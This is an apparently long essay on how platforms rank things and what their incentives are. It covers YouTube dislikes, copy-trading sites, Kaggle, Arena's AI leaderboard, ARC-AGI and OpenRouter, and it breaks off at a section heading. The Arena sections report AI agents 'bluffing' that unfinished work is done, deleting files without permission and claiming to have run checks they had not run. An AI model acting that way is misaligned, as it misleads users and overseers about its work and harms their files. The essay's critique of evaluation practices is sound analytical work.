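### What viewers lost with the dislike count

YouTube also made dislike counts private in November 2021 (YouTube, 2021). Until then, every video had shown its like and dislike counts. After the change, viewers could still press the dislike button, which continued to influence their recommendations, and creators could still see the exact total.

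YouTube said it hid the dislike count because of harassment. Groups of people were disliking a creator's videos to drive up the count, which Matt Koval, who represented YouTube to creators, compared to "a game with a visible scoreboard", as Social Media Today reported. Earlier that year, YouTube had hidden the count from some viewers as an experiment and found that they took part in fewer such attacks, and that attackers targeted small channels more heavily. Google's *YouTube makes dislikes private, Facebook Subscriptions, more* reports that hiding the count did not reduce viewing. Notebookcheck noted that the company did not publish the experiment's figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much attacks fell.

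YouTube acknowledged that some people had used the dislike count to decide whether to watch. Suppose two videos explain how to fix a boiler, and each has 1,000 likes. One has 20 dislikes and the other, which leaves out a step, has 900. If both counts are shown, a viewer can see that 98% of voters approved of the first and 53% of the second. If only likes are shown, the videos look the same, and this pooling makes the worse one look better than it is. Hiding dislikes can also mislead people about the past. Snopes' *Does Rebecca Black's 'Friday' Have No Dislikes on YouTube?* explained that the song still had its dislikes, probably around 4 million.

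The advertising explanation is that YouTube earns money when people watch, and a large dislike count drives some viewers away before they see an advertisement. Many videos are also advertisements. In 2016, people who objected to the mostly female cast of a new *Ghostbusters* film drove up the dislikes on its trailer, which Snopes gives as an example of a dislike attack. The studio was both a victim of the kind YouTube described and a company trying to sell tickets. VideoNuze recalled that YouTube's own videos had also drawn a huge wave of dislikes, three years before the company hid the count.

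Viewers now see a more flattering picture than creators do, but comparing the two displays of the same data can't show why YouTube made the change. The experiment supports YouTube's stated reason, because hiding the count reduced attacks. YouTube reported no result on whether viewers went on to choose worse videos. Viewing did not fall, which reassured a company that depends on viewing, but viewers might have watched just as much while choosing less well.

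Harassment explains why YouTube acted, but it doesn't explain as well why YouTube hid the dislike count on every channel. If small channels suffered most, YouTube could have hidden the count only for them. It could also have ignored dislikes from people who had barely watched, or frozen the count during a sudden surge. Each of these would have been harder to run, and determined attackers would have found ways around some of them. But hiding the count everywhere also removed a warning to viewers about videos from large commercial channels, and it hurt nothing that YouTube measured. I think that YouTube's concern for creators was genuine and that the lack of any measured harm made the bluntest remedy easy to choose.

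In June 2026 YouTube went further and began removing the dislike button from Shorts, replacing the thumbs-up with a heart and the thumbs-down with a "Not Interested" option. YouTube said a dislike could mean anything from bad sound to a difference in taste. It had also argued that women received a disproportionate number of dislikes (Tubefilter, 2026). Both points suggest that the old count was a poor measure of quality. But a heart is just as ambiguous, and YouTube still shows the number of hearts.

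### Why lucky traders top the leaderboard

On copy-trading sites such as eToro and ZuluTrade, users can see other traders' results and copy their trades automatically. These sites often rank traders by recent return, and they typically earn money on each trade, through a commission or the gap between buying and selling prices. A leaderboard therefore benefits the host if it persuades people to trade, whether or not the leaders have any skill.

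Suppose 1,000 traders each make ten random guesses about whether a price will rise or fall, and each bet wins or loses 5% of the trader's account. The chance of guessing all ten correctly is 1 in 1,024, so about one trader will do it and finish 63% up. About ten more will get nine right and finish 47% up. The top ten traders on the leaderboard will therefore have been right at least nine times in ten, and a newcomer would find it hard to believe that they were guessing. In the next ten bets, they will get five right on average, like everyone else.

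Now suppose that half the traders are bolder and risk 10% of their account on each bet. A bold trader who gets eight right finishes 74% up, which beats even a cautious trader who gets all ten right. About 27 of the 500 bold traders will do this well or better, so they fill the first page. About 27 others will get eight or more wrong and lose at least 48%. A ranking by return puts the first group at the top, so people who copy the leaders also copy their risk-taking. It puts the second group at the bottom, where few people look, though the loss warnings that some regulators require on leveraged trading may reveal some of those losses.

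The host earns the same either way. If each account holds $1,000 and the host charges $2 a trade, the first ten bets bring in $20,000. If 500 newcomers then copy the leaders for another ten bets, they bring in another $10,000. On average, each newcomer will break even before fees and lose $20 after them.

In *Copy Trading* (Management Science, 2020), the economists Jose Apesteguia, Jörg Oechssler and Simon Weidenholzer tested how such displays affect behaviour in an experimental asset market. Participants who were shown how successful others had been took significantly more risk, and the increase was larger still when they could also copy others directly. The economists conclude that copy-trading sites could lead people to take excessive risks.

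The experiment isolates the effect of the display, which would be hard to do with data from a real site because people who join a copy-trading site may already like risk. The experiment doesn't show that sites designed their leaderboards for this purpose. Most traders ask about return first, so a host might display it simply because users want it. Laboratory participants also risk less than people investing their savings, so the effect may differ in size on a real site.

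Some traders may have real skill, but a ranking by recent return would be a poor way to find them. A trader who guesses right 55% of the time has a valuable edge, but after ten bets nobody could tell them from a random guesser. After 400 bets, the trader would have about 220 right, which is two standard deviations above the 200 expected from chance. Even then, about 23 of 1,000 random guessers would do as well. A host that wanted to help users find skilled traders would use the data it already holds to show long records, adjust them for risk and include the accounts that had failed.

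### Kaggle's public and private leaderboards

Kaggle runs machine learning contests in which entrants build models that predict something, such as which customers will cancel a contract. A company or other sponsor usually pays for the contest and puts up the prize because it wants a model that works. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) mentions that Netflix once ran such a contest.

Entrants train their models on data that includes the answers, then submit predictions for test data that doesn't. Kaggle compares these predictions with answers that it keeps secret. During the contest, it scores each submission on one part of the test data and shows the results on a public leaderboard. When the contest closes, it determines the winners from a private leaderboard, which ranks entrants by their previously hidden scores on the rest of the test data.

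Kaggle needs the private part because entrants can learn from their scores on the public part. Suppose the public part has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an entrant who knows nothing submits 100 sets of random answers. Each will score close to 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below. The entrant reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, then answers each question with the majority view of the 100 sets. The slight advantages add up, and the combined answers score about 60% on the public part. They still score about 50% on the private part, because the feedback was only about the public answers. Few entrants cheat like this, but anyone who repeatedly adjusts a model and keeps whatever raises the public score is doing a milder version of the same thing. This is called overfitting, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in one set of data so that it does worse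 on others.

The public ranking can therefore be very wrong. Kaggle ranks entrants on it by their best public score, so someone could in theory lead for a month and finish last, as *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) points out. To limit the problem, Kaggle restricts how often people can submit and, to some extent, how many decimal places it shows. Blum and Hardt proposed a stronger remedy, in which the leaderboard changes an entrant's score only when a new submission beats the old one by a clear margin. The entrant with 100 random sets would then learn almost nothing from most of them.

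Entrants seem to overfit much less than they could. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) describes a 2019 analysis of Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of large-scale overfitting. The analysis attributed poor final scores more to differences between the public and private test data than to repeated use of the public data. *Kaggle Chronicles* examined submission scores over time and found that public and private scores generally rose and fell together, although both varied considerably. Blum and Hardt, however, noted many complaints on Kaggle's forums about inflated public scores. These complaints can be consistent with the other findings if most contests have plenty of test data and a few do not. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* also cites research on model tuning in which scores deteriorated more often on datasets of about 1,000 observations or fewer.

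The private leaderboard probably helps explain the low rate of overfitting. Entrants would have a strong reason to chase the public score if it determined the prize, but they have little reason to when they know the prize depends on unseen data. The low rate is therefore evidence that the design works as a whole, and it doesn't show that a public leaderboard alone would be accurate.

Kaggle uses the public leaderboard to encourage participation, since it lets entrants see their progress and gives them a reason to try again. It uses the private leaderboard to choose the winner. A trading site typically uses one ranking for both purposes.

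### When a contest host wants the right winner

Kaggle's sponsors lose money if the wrong entrant wins. A sponsor that receives an overfitted model has paid for predictions that fail when it uses them, and it is unlikely to pay for another contest. Kaggle therefore has a reason to rank entrants accurately, even if the ranking disappoints most of them. Bond issuers, who pay for their own ratings, have the opposite interest, because a rating that is too high saves them money.

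Kaggle also has an easier job than most hosts because it can check every prediction against a known answer, unlike a site that collects votes on AI answers, and can hide part of the data with little effort. But trading sites can measure returns just as easily, so this does not fully explain why Kaggle uses a hidden final test while trading sites rank by last month's results.

Copiers on a trading site pay the host and also bear the losses from a wrongly ranked leader, but they are less able than Kaggle's sponsors to detect the error. A sponsor can run the winning model on new data and see if it fails. A copier who loses money can't easily tell whether the trader lacks skill or had a bad month, and may respond by choosing another name from the same leaderboard. A host profits from an accurate ranking only if the people who pay it can recognise a wrong winner as well as be harmed by one. Trivago's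 users were in a similar position to copiers, since a traveller who overpaid had no easy way to notice.

Podtrac, for example, sells audience measurement to podcasters, networks and advertisers, and an advertiser who buys space based on an inflated count loses money. After YouTube loosened how it counts public views, Podtrac announced that its podcast rankings would use engaged views.

Changing a trading site's fee might change its incentives, depending on how the new fee works. If the site took 10% of copiers' profits instead of charging per trade, then on a fair bet that wins or loses $50 it would collect $5 half the time and nothing otherwise. It would earn $2.50 on average, and copiers would lose that amount on average. Doubling the size of the bet would double the site's income, so it would still gain from listing the boldest traders first. A fee that also shrank when copiers lost money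 would put the site in a position closer to that of a Kaggle sponsor.

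## AI leaderboards and evaluation companies

AI developers pay Arena, the best-known site for ranking AI models, to test their models before release, and they also compete on its public leaderboard. A developer choosing between versions of an unreleased model wants accurate results, as Kaggle's sponsors do. After releasing a model, the developer benefits from a high public score even if the score is inaccurate. Arena uses votes from the same visitors for both the pre-release tests and the public leaderboard.

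### How votes become a score

A visitor to Arena types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that is similar, according to Arena's *FAQ*, to the Elo ratings of chess players. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, then

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

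Arena's software calculates the scores that best fit all the recorded votes. Two models with the same score each win half their battles against each other, and a 100-point lead means winning 64% of them. A simple win rate would mislead readers because some models face stronger opponents than others. For example, a model that wins half its battles against an opponent on 1,200 scores 1,200, while a model that wins 64% against an opponent on 1,000 scores only 1,100.

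*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site, lists what the method assumes. If model A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A should tend to beat C, so the software can rank A above C even if they never meet. Battles must connect every model to every other, directly or through a chain of opponents. The votes behind a score must also be a fair sample of how the model performs, and the audit's main criticism is that private testing breaks this condition.

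Chance affects every score as well. After about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score's standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is about 10 points. Halving it takes four times as many votes. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, and most models collect more.

### From research project to company

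Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley. By April 2025 it had evaluated more than 400 models and run more than 300 evaluations of unreleased ones, according to LMArena (2025), as the site was then called. That month the researchers Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang formed a company with Ion Stoica, the professor who had advised them.

Arena began charging on 16 September 2025, the date it gives for the launch of AI Evaluations. LMArena's *New Product* describes this service as detailed analysis of how users respond to a customer's models, with sample feedback and agreed delivery dates. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) reached $30 million by December 2025 and $100 million by June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so this income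 would shrink if developers ran fewer tests.

Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026, three times its value eight months earlier, according to Reuters. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

A position on the leaderboard is also valuable to developers. The Next Web notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models.

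### Customers and shareholders

Arena describes its customers only as AI developers and other businesses. *Investing in LMArena* (Midha, 2025) names OpenAI, Google and xAI as companies that tested models on the site. But Midha wrote it for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of Arena, almost four months before the paid service existed, so it doesn't prove that the three companies pay for testing now. At least one of them probably does, since few other companies release enough models to need $100 million worth of testing a year.

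Reports conflict on whether any AI developer owns shares in Arena. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all invested. It added that Arena's founders defended this as "structural neutrality", arguing that no backer could gain influence without the others noticing. The company's own January 2026 list of investors, in LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, includes only investment firms and the University of California's investment office. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) doesn't name a leading AI developer as an investor either, although Salesforce and Dell, which sell AI products, invested through their venture arms.

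These lists are better evidence than CryptoRank's report, and based on them, the big developers are unlikely to own part of Arena directly. There are indirect links, though, because the two firms that led Arena's October round each own part of a company it ranks. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed has invested in Anthropic.

Arena's fees probably create a stronger incentive than its shareholders do. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, reports that Arena's income grows with the number of evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts that customers run. A developer that pays to test 20 versions of a model therefore brings Arena more income than one that pays to test two.

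Unlike credit-rating agencies that charge issuers and decide the grades themselves, Arena can't simply give a customer a better score, because its visitors decide which model wins each battle. But Arena does decide who may test models privately, how many versions they may test, which results become public and how often each model appears. If its revenue model distorts the leaderboard, it most likely does so through these rules, and critics had objected to several of them before the company sold anything.

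### The best of 27

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised the high Arena score of a version tuned for conversation. Meta never released that version, and the public one ranked much lower. LMArena said Meta should have been more open about the difference.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported how many unreleased models each developer had been testing. Several of its researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. In battle records from January to March 2025, the researchers found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta variants on the leaderboard for image understanding brought its total to 43. Reka, a small developer, had one, and university laboratories had none. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, knew that Arena allowed anonymous previews, which its users enjoy, but was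 surprised by how many there were.

Developers can test private variants of a model on LMArena, where the variants appear in battles under codenames. The developer sees how each one scores and chooses which to release. LMArena then adds the released model to the leaderboard under its official name, but the other variants' scores stay private, so disclosure is selective.

Reporting only the highest score among many variants inflates the result even when the variants are identical. Suppose that Meta's 27 variants were equally good and that each score had a standard error of 10 points. The highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, because the largest of 27 random errors averages about two standard errors above zero. A rival's single entry that was really 10 points stronger would usually rank below Meta's top variant.

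In practice, variants also differ in how much users like them. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner would appear about 45 points above the average variant. About 36 of those points would reflect a real preference among voters, and only 9 would be luck. Private testing therefore both selects a better variant and inflates its score, and the dispute between Arena and its critics is largely about which effect matters more.

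*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated how much a developer gains by testing several variants and publishing only the best score. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from 20. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, these gains imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. Both are much larger than the sampling error after a thousand votes, so the simulated gains apply to developers whose variants differ considerably.

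The researchers also ran a test on the live site, entering the same small Cohere model twice without telling Arena. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Private tests give developers data as well as scores, because developers see what users ask. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The audit estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. Arena had officially retired only 47 models, but another 205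 had almost stopped appearing without any announcement.

To test how much Arena data helps, researchers trained a model on mixtures containing none, 30% or 70% Arena data. Training on the 70% mixture more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of test questions whose results closely track the leaderboard's, but gave little benefit on other tasks. This suggests that developers with more Arena data can raise their Arena scores without improving their models much in general.

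### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomed some of the recommendations and disputed much of the evidence.

| Point in dispute | *The Leaderboard Illusion* | LMArena |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from private testing | About 50 to 100 points in simulations | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive |
| The same model entered twice | 17 points and four places apart | Within the expected statistical noise |
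| Who could test privately | A few preferred developers | Any developer, as capacity allowed |
| Open models' share of the leaderboard | 8.8%, as LMArena quotes the claim | 40.9% |
| Gain from training on Arena data | Up to 112% on Arena-Hard | Unproven, because Arena-Hard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge |

LMArena was right that the simulated gains came from an assumed spread of scores, not from measurements on its site. Its own figure of 11 points is plausible, because with 3,000 votes per model, scores have a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good models would appear about 14 points too high. But this covers only the gain from luck. LMArena regards the rest as an improvement to the model, and told The Decoder that if testing helps developers optimise for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". A reader who shares those preferences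 would agree, but someone choosing a model to check contracts might not.

The two sides largely agree on the facts about the duplicate models. As LMArena argued, a 17-point gap between two copies is ordinary noise for scores based on so few votes. A developer that enters many variants and publishes the best one benefits from that noise.

The dispute over open models depends partly on definitions. LMArena counted models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and said that the 8.8% figure left them out. The dispute over access is harder to settle. LMArena said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, and that large developers submit more models because they build more. It also pointed out that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Those rules, published by LMSYS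 (2024), the Berkeley group that ran the site, limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. In the same reply, LMArena promised to state that developers may test several variants, which a developer reading the old rules might not have known, let alone that it could enter 27.

One objection to the claim that Arena data helps a model climb Arena's rankings looks weaker now than it did in 2025. In October 2026 Arena announced that its researchers had trained an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, on 5 million Arena votes combined with explicit quality criteria. The model rose to second place on Arena's live text-to-image leaderboard. This result supports the claim because it comes from human votes on the real site, although image models may respond differently from chatbots and most developers have fewer than 5 million votes.

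### The rules since 2025

Arena made several changes it had promised. The April 2026 policy explicitly lets every developer test multiple variants before release, within system limits. Arena also now keeps a public list of the models it has retired. If a developer tested a model anonymously before releasing it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the public version collects enough new votes.

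The last change reduces the effect of luck, but how much depends on the number of new votes and which models the rule covers. In the example of 27 equal variants, the winner starts with about 1,200 votes and a score 20 points too high. If Arena pools these with 2,000 new votes, the excess falls to about 7.5 points, and reducing it to 2 takes almost 11,000 new votes. In 2025 the company proposed removing the label after 2,000 new votes and applying it only to developers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule is stricter in that it applies to any model tested anonymously, but it doesn't specify a number of votes.

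Arena also responded to the complaint about how often models appear, saying that it reweights votes so that showing a model more often doesn't bias its score. Reweighting doesn't change who gets the data, though, and Arena still shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with their developers. At least 20% of battles must be between public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one.

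Arena did not adopt the audit's proposals to cap the number of private variants and to stop developers from withdrawing them. A developer can still end a private test at any time, while the test of a public model must run until Arena publishes the score.

When LMArena launched its paid service, it promised to keep the leaderboard free to read and to rank all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". Under this promise, LMArena can't sell positions, but it could still sell developers the information they need to choose the variant that will rank highest.

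### What outsiders cannot check

Arena is more open about its calculations than most of the hosts discussed so far. According to its list of research posts, it published its ranking software in December 2025 and the full history of its leaderboards in April 2026. Anyone can run the software on the portion of votes that Arena releases and check whether the scores follow from them, whereas Trivago's users had no comparable way to check.

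Most of the information still missing from Arena's leaderboard concerns private tests. Readers see a model's score but not how many variants its developer tested first, how those variants scored, or how much data the developer received. If Arena displayed "best of 27" beside a score, readers could allow for the luck involved in picking the highest of 27 results.

Arena began selling evaluations in September 2025, which also allows a before-and-after comparison, as S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 did. Researchers could use the leaderboard history to check whether customers' scores rose relative to other developers' after they began to pay. They would need to know which developers were customers and when each one started, which Arena doesn't publish. A rise would not prove that payment biased the scores, because customers also receive feedback that may improve their models.

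Arena has a strong reason to keep its scores honest. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* argues that the business works only if buyers believe that nobody can buy a place on the public leaderboard, and that doubt would reduce both voter participation and evaluation sales. Yelp is in a similar position, since its advertisers pay to reach people who trust its reviews. But the argument applies only to bias that people would notice. Private testing had gone on for at least a year before the audit counted the variants, and the company's revenue has grown greatly since.

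Arena ran more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models before it had a product to sell, so paid evaluations can't be why private testing began. They may explain why it has continued with so few limits.

### Whether users choose the better answer

Even a fair count of votes is informative only if people tend to vote for the better answer. They do on many requests, because they can see whether a joke is funny or a web page looks right. They are worse at judging answers that need an expert to check, and a long, well-formatted, confident reply may beat a short, correct one.

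Arena tries to correct for the effect of style on votes with a method it calls style control. It uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much features such as answer length contribute to winning, then removes that amount from each model's score. Suppose one model beats another in 60% of battles, a lead of about 70 points, and writes answers twice as long. If doubling the length adds an average of 50 points across the site, style control reduces the lead to about 20. The correction is imperfect because a longer answer may cover more of what the user asked.

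Arena has also added leaderboards that rely less on voters' quick impressions. Since December 2025 it has compared models on prompts from experts, and in July 2026 it introduced a ranking that combines preference with factual accuracy. The same month it added automatic scores that appear before enough people have voted. But in September Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, so automatic scores that depend on such judges also need correcting.

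For agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing software over many steps, Arena replaced paired votes altogether. It assigns a model to each session at random and measures what happens. Arena began with five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake when the user pointed it out
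- how quickly it recovered after a computer command failed
- whether it tried to use tools that did not exist

Each model's result is its difference from the average model. If 70% of a model's tasks succeed and the average is 60%, it scores 10 points on that signal. Random assignment prevents a model from doing well merely because it got easier tasks.

The first three signals still depend on what the user notices. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as finished, which it calls bluffing. If the user believes the bluff, they will click the approve button and may add praise, which raises the agent's score.

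### The Alignment Index

The Alignment Index, which Arena released on 8 October 2026, tries to measure this kind of failure directly by comparing 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. According to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the index covers three faults: doing things the user did not ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have completed a task.

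Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. The order was different in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, where a newer Fable model, Claude Fable 5.2, led by 107 points and OpenAI's best entry was sixth. The change of model version explains part of the difference, but the developer with the best coding model does not necessarily have the one that is most honest about its code, and a single ranking would hide this.

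The index is informative in principle because it counts failures that voters would often miss. Arena also published unflattering examples, including agents that deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they hadn't. Publishing these examples suggests that Arena wasn't only trying to please AI developers.

But rare failures are hard to rank. If Arena divided the sessions evenly, each model had about 3,300. A model that lied about finishing in 1% of them would have done so 33 times, compared with about 43 times for a model with a true rate of 1.3%. Chance could easily produce that difference, so neighbouring places in such a ranking may mean little. The ranking also depends on how Arena decides that an agent has lied, which is harder than counting votes.

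Arena announced the index on the same day as its $200 million investment, and said the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. Such checks are worth money, especially to businesses deciding whether to trust an agent with their files. If those businesses provided most of Arena's income, its incentives would be closer to those of a rater paid by its readers. For now, Arena also wants the developers it ranks as customers.

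The growing number of leaderboards similarly helps readers with particular needs and gives more developers a first place to advertise. Someone who needs a cheap coding agent learns more from the Coding Index than from a general ranking, because the index gives the median cost per task as well as a score. That cost is $33.11 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $2.17 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The page also labels three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as "Frontier", "Daily Driver" and "Efficient".

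### Evaluators with other sources of income

Arena's main rivals do not all depend on the developers they rate, though most have some financial connection to them.

| Host | Main source of income | Connection to the developers it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Fees for private evaluations | Developers are customers |
| Design Arena | Private evaluations and preference data | Developers are customers |
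| Scale | Training data and related services | Developers are customers, and Meta owns 49% |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscriptions and custom benchmarking | Some AI companies are customers |
| Epoch AI | Grants, with some commissioned work | OpenAI paid for one of its benchmarks |
| ARC Prize | Donations | Developers submit models for testing |

Design Arena, where visitors compare designs made by AI models, has nearly the same revenue model as Arena. Sacra's *Design Arena private evaluation services* reports that most of its income comes from selling private evaluations and preference data to AI developers. Sacra's *Design Arena B2B Data Model* estimates annualised revenue of $60 million for a company of about ten people. Both platforms probably arrived at this model because AI developers will pay for data from votes, while visitors will vote for free but won't pay.

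Yupp, a third site where the public compared AI models, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million. Its failure shows that a crowd of voters is not enough to keep such a site open, though it doesn't prove that an independent host can't survive.

Scale, which sells human feedback for training AI models, also publishes leaderboards. Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025, a closer tie than any confirmed for Arena. Scale keeps many of its test questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers but also harder for outsiders to check how Scale scores Meta's models. Artificial Analysis, which compares models on quality, speed and price, earns money from AI companies and from businesses that use its data. Businesses choosing between models want accurate comparisons, so the income from them gives Artificial Analysis a reason not to flatter AI companies.

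Epoch AI is a non-profit research group that relies largely on grants, but OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. Epoch later acknowledged that it should have been more open, and it held back a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen. Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but people doubted the score because they learned who had paid for the test only after seeing the result.

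### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize, a non-profit, runs ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that ARC Prize had verified the result.

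That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The setup is the software that presents the task to a model and passes on its actions. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. OpenAI's model ranks ahead of Fable 5.2 if its 100% score is used, but behind it if both are compared on the standard setup.

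Both OpenAI scores are accurate. The 100% better shows what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with software that suits it, which matters to customers who will use it that way. The 70.3% is better for comparing it with other models, because all the models were tested under the same conditions. Even the standard score isn't perfectly neutral, since a common setup may suit one model better than another. Only a test of Claude Fable 5.2 with software adapted for it would show whether OpenAI's model is ahead or the 100% mainly reflects the benefit of adaptation.

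The setup also affects some tests more than others. Arena tried 21 combinations of coding models and the software around them, and found that the choice of software could change the cost considerably even where success rates were similar. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the setup moved GPT-6.2 Astra's score by almost 30 percentage points.

ARC Prize's funding gives it little reason to favour OpenAI, and it published the lower score along with the 100%. But an independent host has little control over which score most people see, because a developer advertising its model or a journalist writing a headline can still cite the 100% and leave out the setup.

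## Rankings in AI model marketplaces

Software developers often buy access to AI models through a marketplace, and many marketplaces publish their own rankings. These rankings usually measure how much people use a model, whereas Arena and ARC Prize try to measure how well it performs.

A customer sends a request to the marketplace, which forwards it to a provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers. Some models have a single provider, but any company can run an open-weight model, so a popular one may have many. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word.

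### What the marketplaces charge

OpenRouter gives developers one account for hundreds of models. It passes on providers' prices without a markup and charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credits. *Unified Billing*, from the cloud company Cloudflare, describes a similar arrangement, with a 5% fee on credits, no markup on outside providers' prices, and access to models on Cloudflare's own service. Hugging Face, where developers share open models, sells team plans from $20 per user a month and computing from $0.60 an hour, and takes no service fee on requests to outside providers.

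OpenRouter and Cloudflare charge the same percentage whichever model a customer buys, so neither has Trivago's reason to favour the highest bidder. They still earn more when customers spend more. A 5.5% fee brings in $5.50 when a customer spends $100 on an expensive model, and $0.55 when a customer spends $10 on a cheap one. A marketplace that ranked models only to increase its fee revenue would put the expensive ones first.

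### OpenRouter's token ranking

OpenRouter instead ranks models by the tokens they process, counting both the customer's input and the model's answer. This order favours cheap models. In one week of late October 2026, models from Chinese developers took the first five places, and Claude Opus 5.5 came seventh. Two of the top ten were free versions, on which OpenRouter earned no percentage fee.

The fee therefore gives OpenRouter an incentive to display a different ranking. OpenRouter might still benefit from ranking by tokens, because a large token total shows heavy use and so advertises the marketplace. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reported that OpenRouter was processing more than a trillion tokens a day. But there is no direct evidence that either motive shaped the ranking. A simpler explanation is that OpenRouter needs a token count for every request to calculate the bill,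 so ranking by tokens was easy.

It is unclear how closely OpenRouter's income follows its traffic. Asplund estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that token volume had nearly tripled since March 2026 while revenue per token had fallen by about 60%, which implies that revenue grew by about 20%. Asplund also estimates that revenue grew 29% a month for four months, which would nearly triple it, so the figures can't all describe the same period.

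### How a wordy model can top the list

Suppose customers try two models on similar tasks. One gives short answers. The other is wordy, and its provider has cut the price by 85% to attract customers.

| | Concise model | Wordy, discounted model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 1,000 | 400 |
| Tokens per task | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| **Tokens processed** | **20 million** | **40 million** |
| Tasks completed | 900 | 240 |
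| Price per million tokens | $2 | $0.30 |
| Customers' total spending | $40 | $12 |
| Cost per completed task | 4.4 cents | 5 cents |
| Marketplace's fee at 5.5% | $2.20 | $0.66 |

The wordy model ranks first with twice as many tokens, although it completes about a quarter as many tasks. Each completed task costs more, even after the discount. If the provider made the model free, the model would keep first place and probably attract more customers, but the marketplace would earn nothing from it.

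Counting requests would put the concise model first here, but a coding agent may send dozens of requests for one task, which can distort request counts. The two measures can differ a lot. In late October a free model from the Chinese company MiniMax ranked fourth by tokens, while all of MiniMax's models together received 2% of requests.

The size of a token varies. OpenRouter's *Daily token totals for top 50 models* explains that each provider counts tokens with its own software, so totals from different providers are not directly comparable. Token use also depends on the software that a customer uses with a model. The research centre imec ran two open models with three coding programs on the same 64 tasks, and every combination solved between 28 and 33 of them. Most generated 3 to 4 million output tokens, but one needed only about 2.1 million. That efficiency would count against the model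 in a token ranking.

### Cost per completed task

OpenRouter warns readers about wordiness and says of its usage charts that "None of them measures users or spend". It also publishes a dataset that comes closer to what a buyer needs, showing customers' median spending per session for each combination of model and agent software.

Cost per session counts failed sessions the same as successful ones, so a model with cheaper sessions can cost more per completed task. If a typical session costs $1 with one model and half of them succeed, a completed task costs about $2. If a typical session costs $1.50 with another model and 90% succeed, a completed task costs about $1.67.

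A marketplace earns its percentage on failed attempts too, which gives it a reason not to publish success rates. OpenRouter also usually can't tell whether a task succeeded, because by default it doesn't log customers' prompts or the models' answers. It could estimate success rates from the sessions of customers who get a 1% discount for allowing logging, though those customers may not be typical.

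### When popularity is useful evidence

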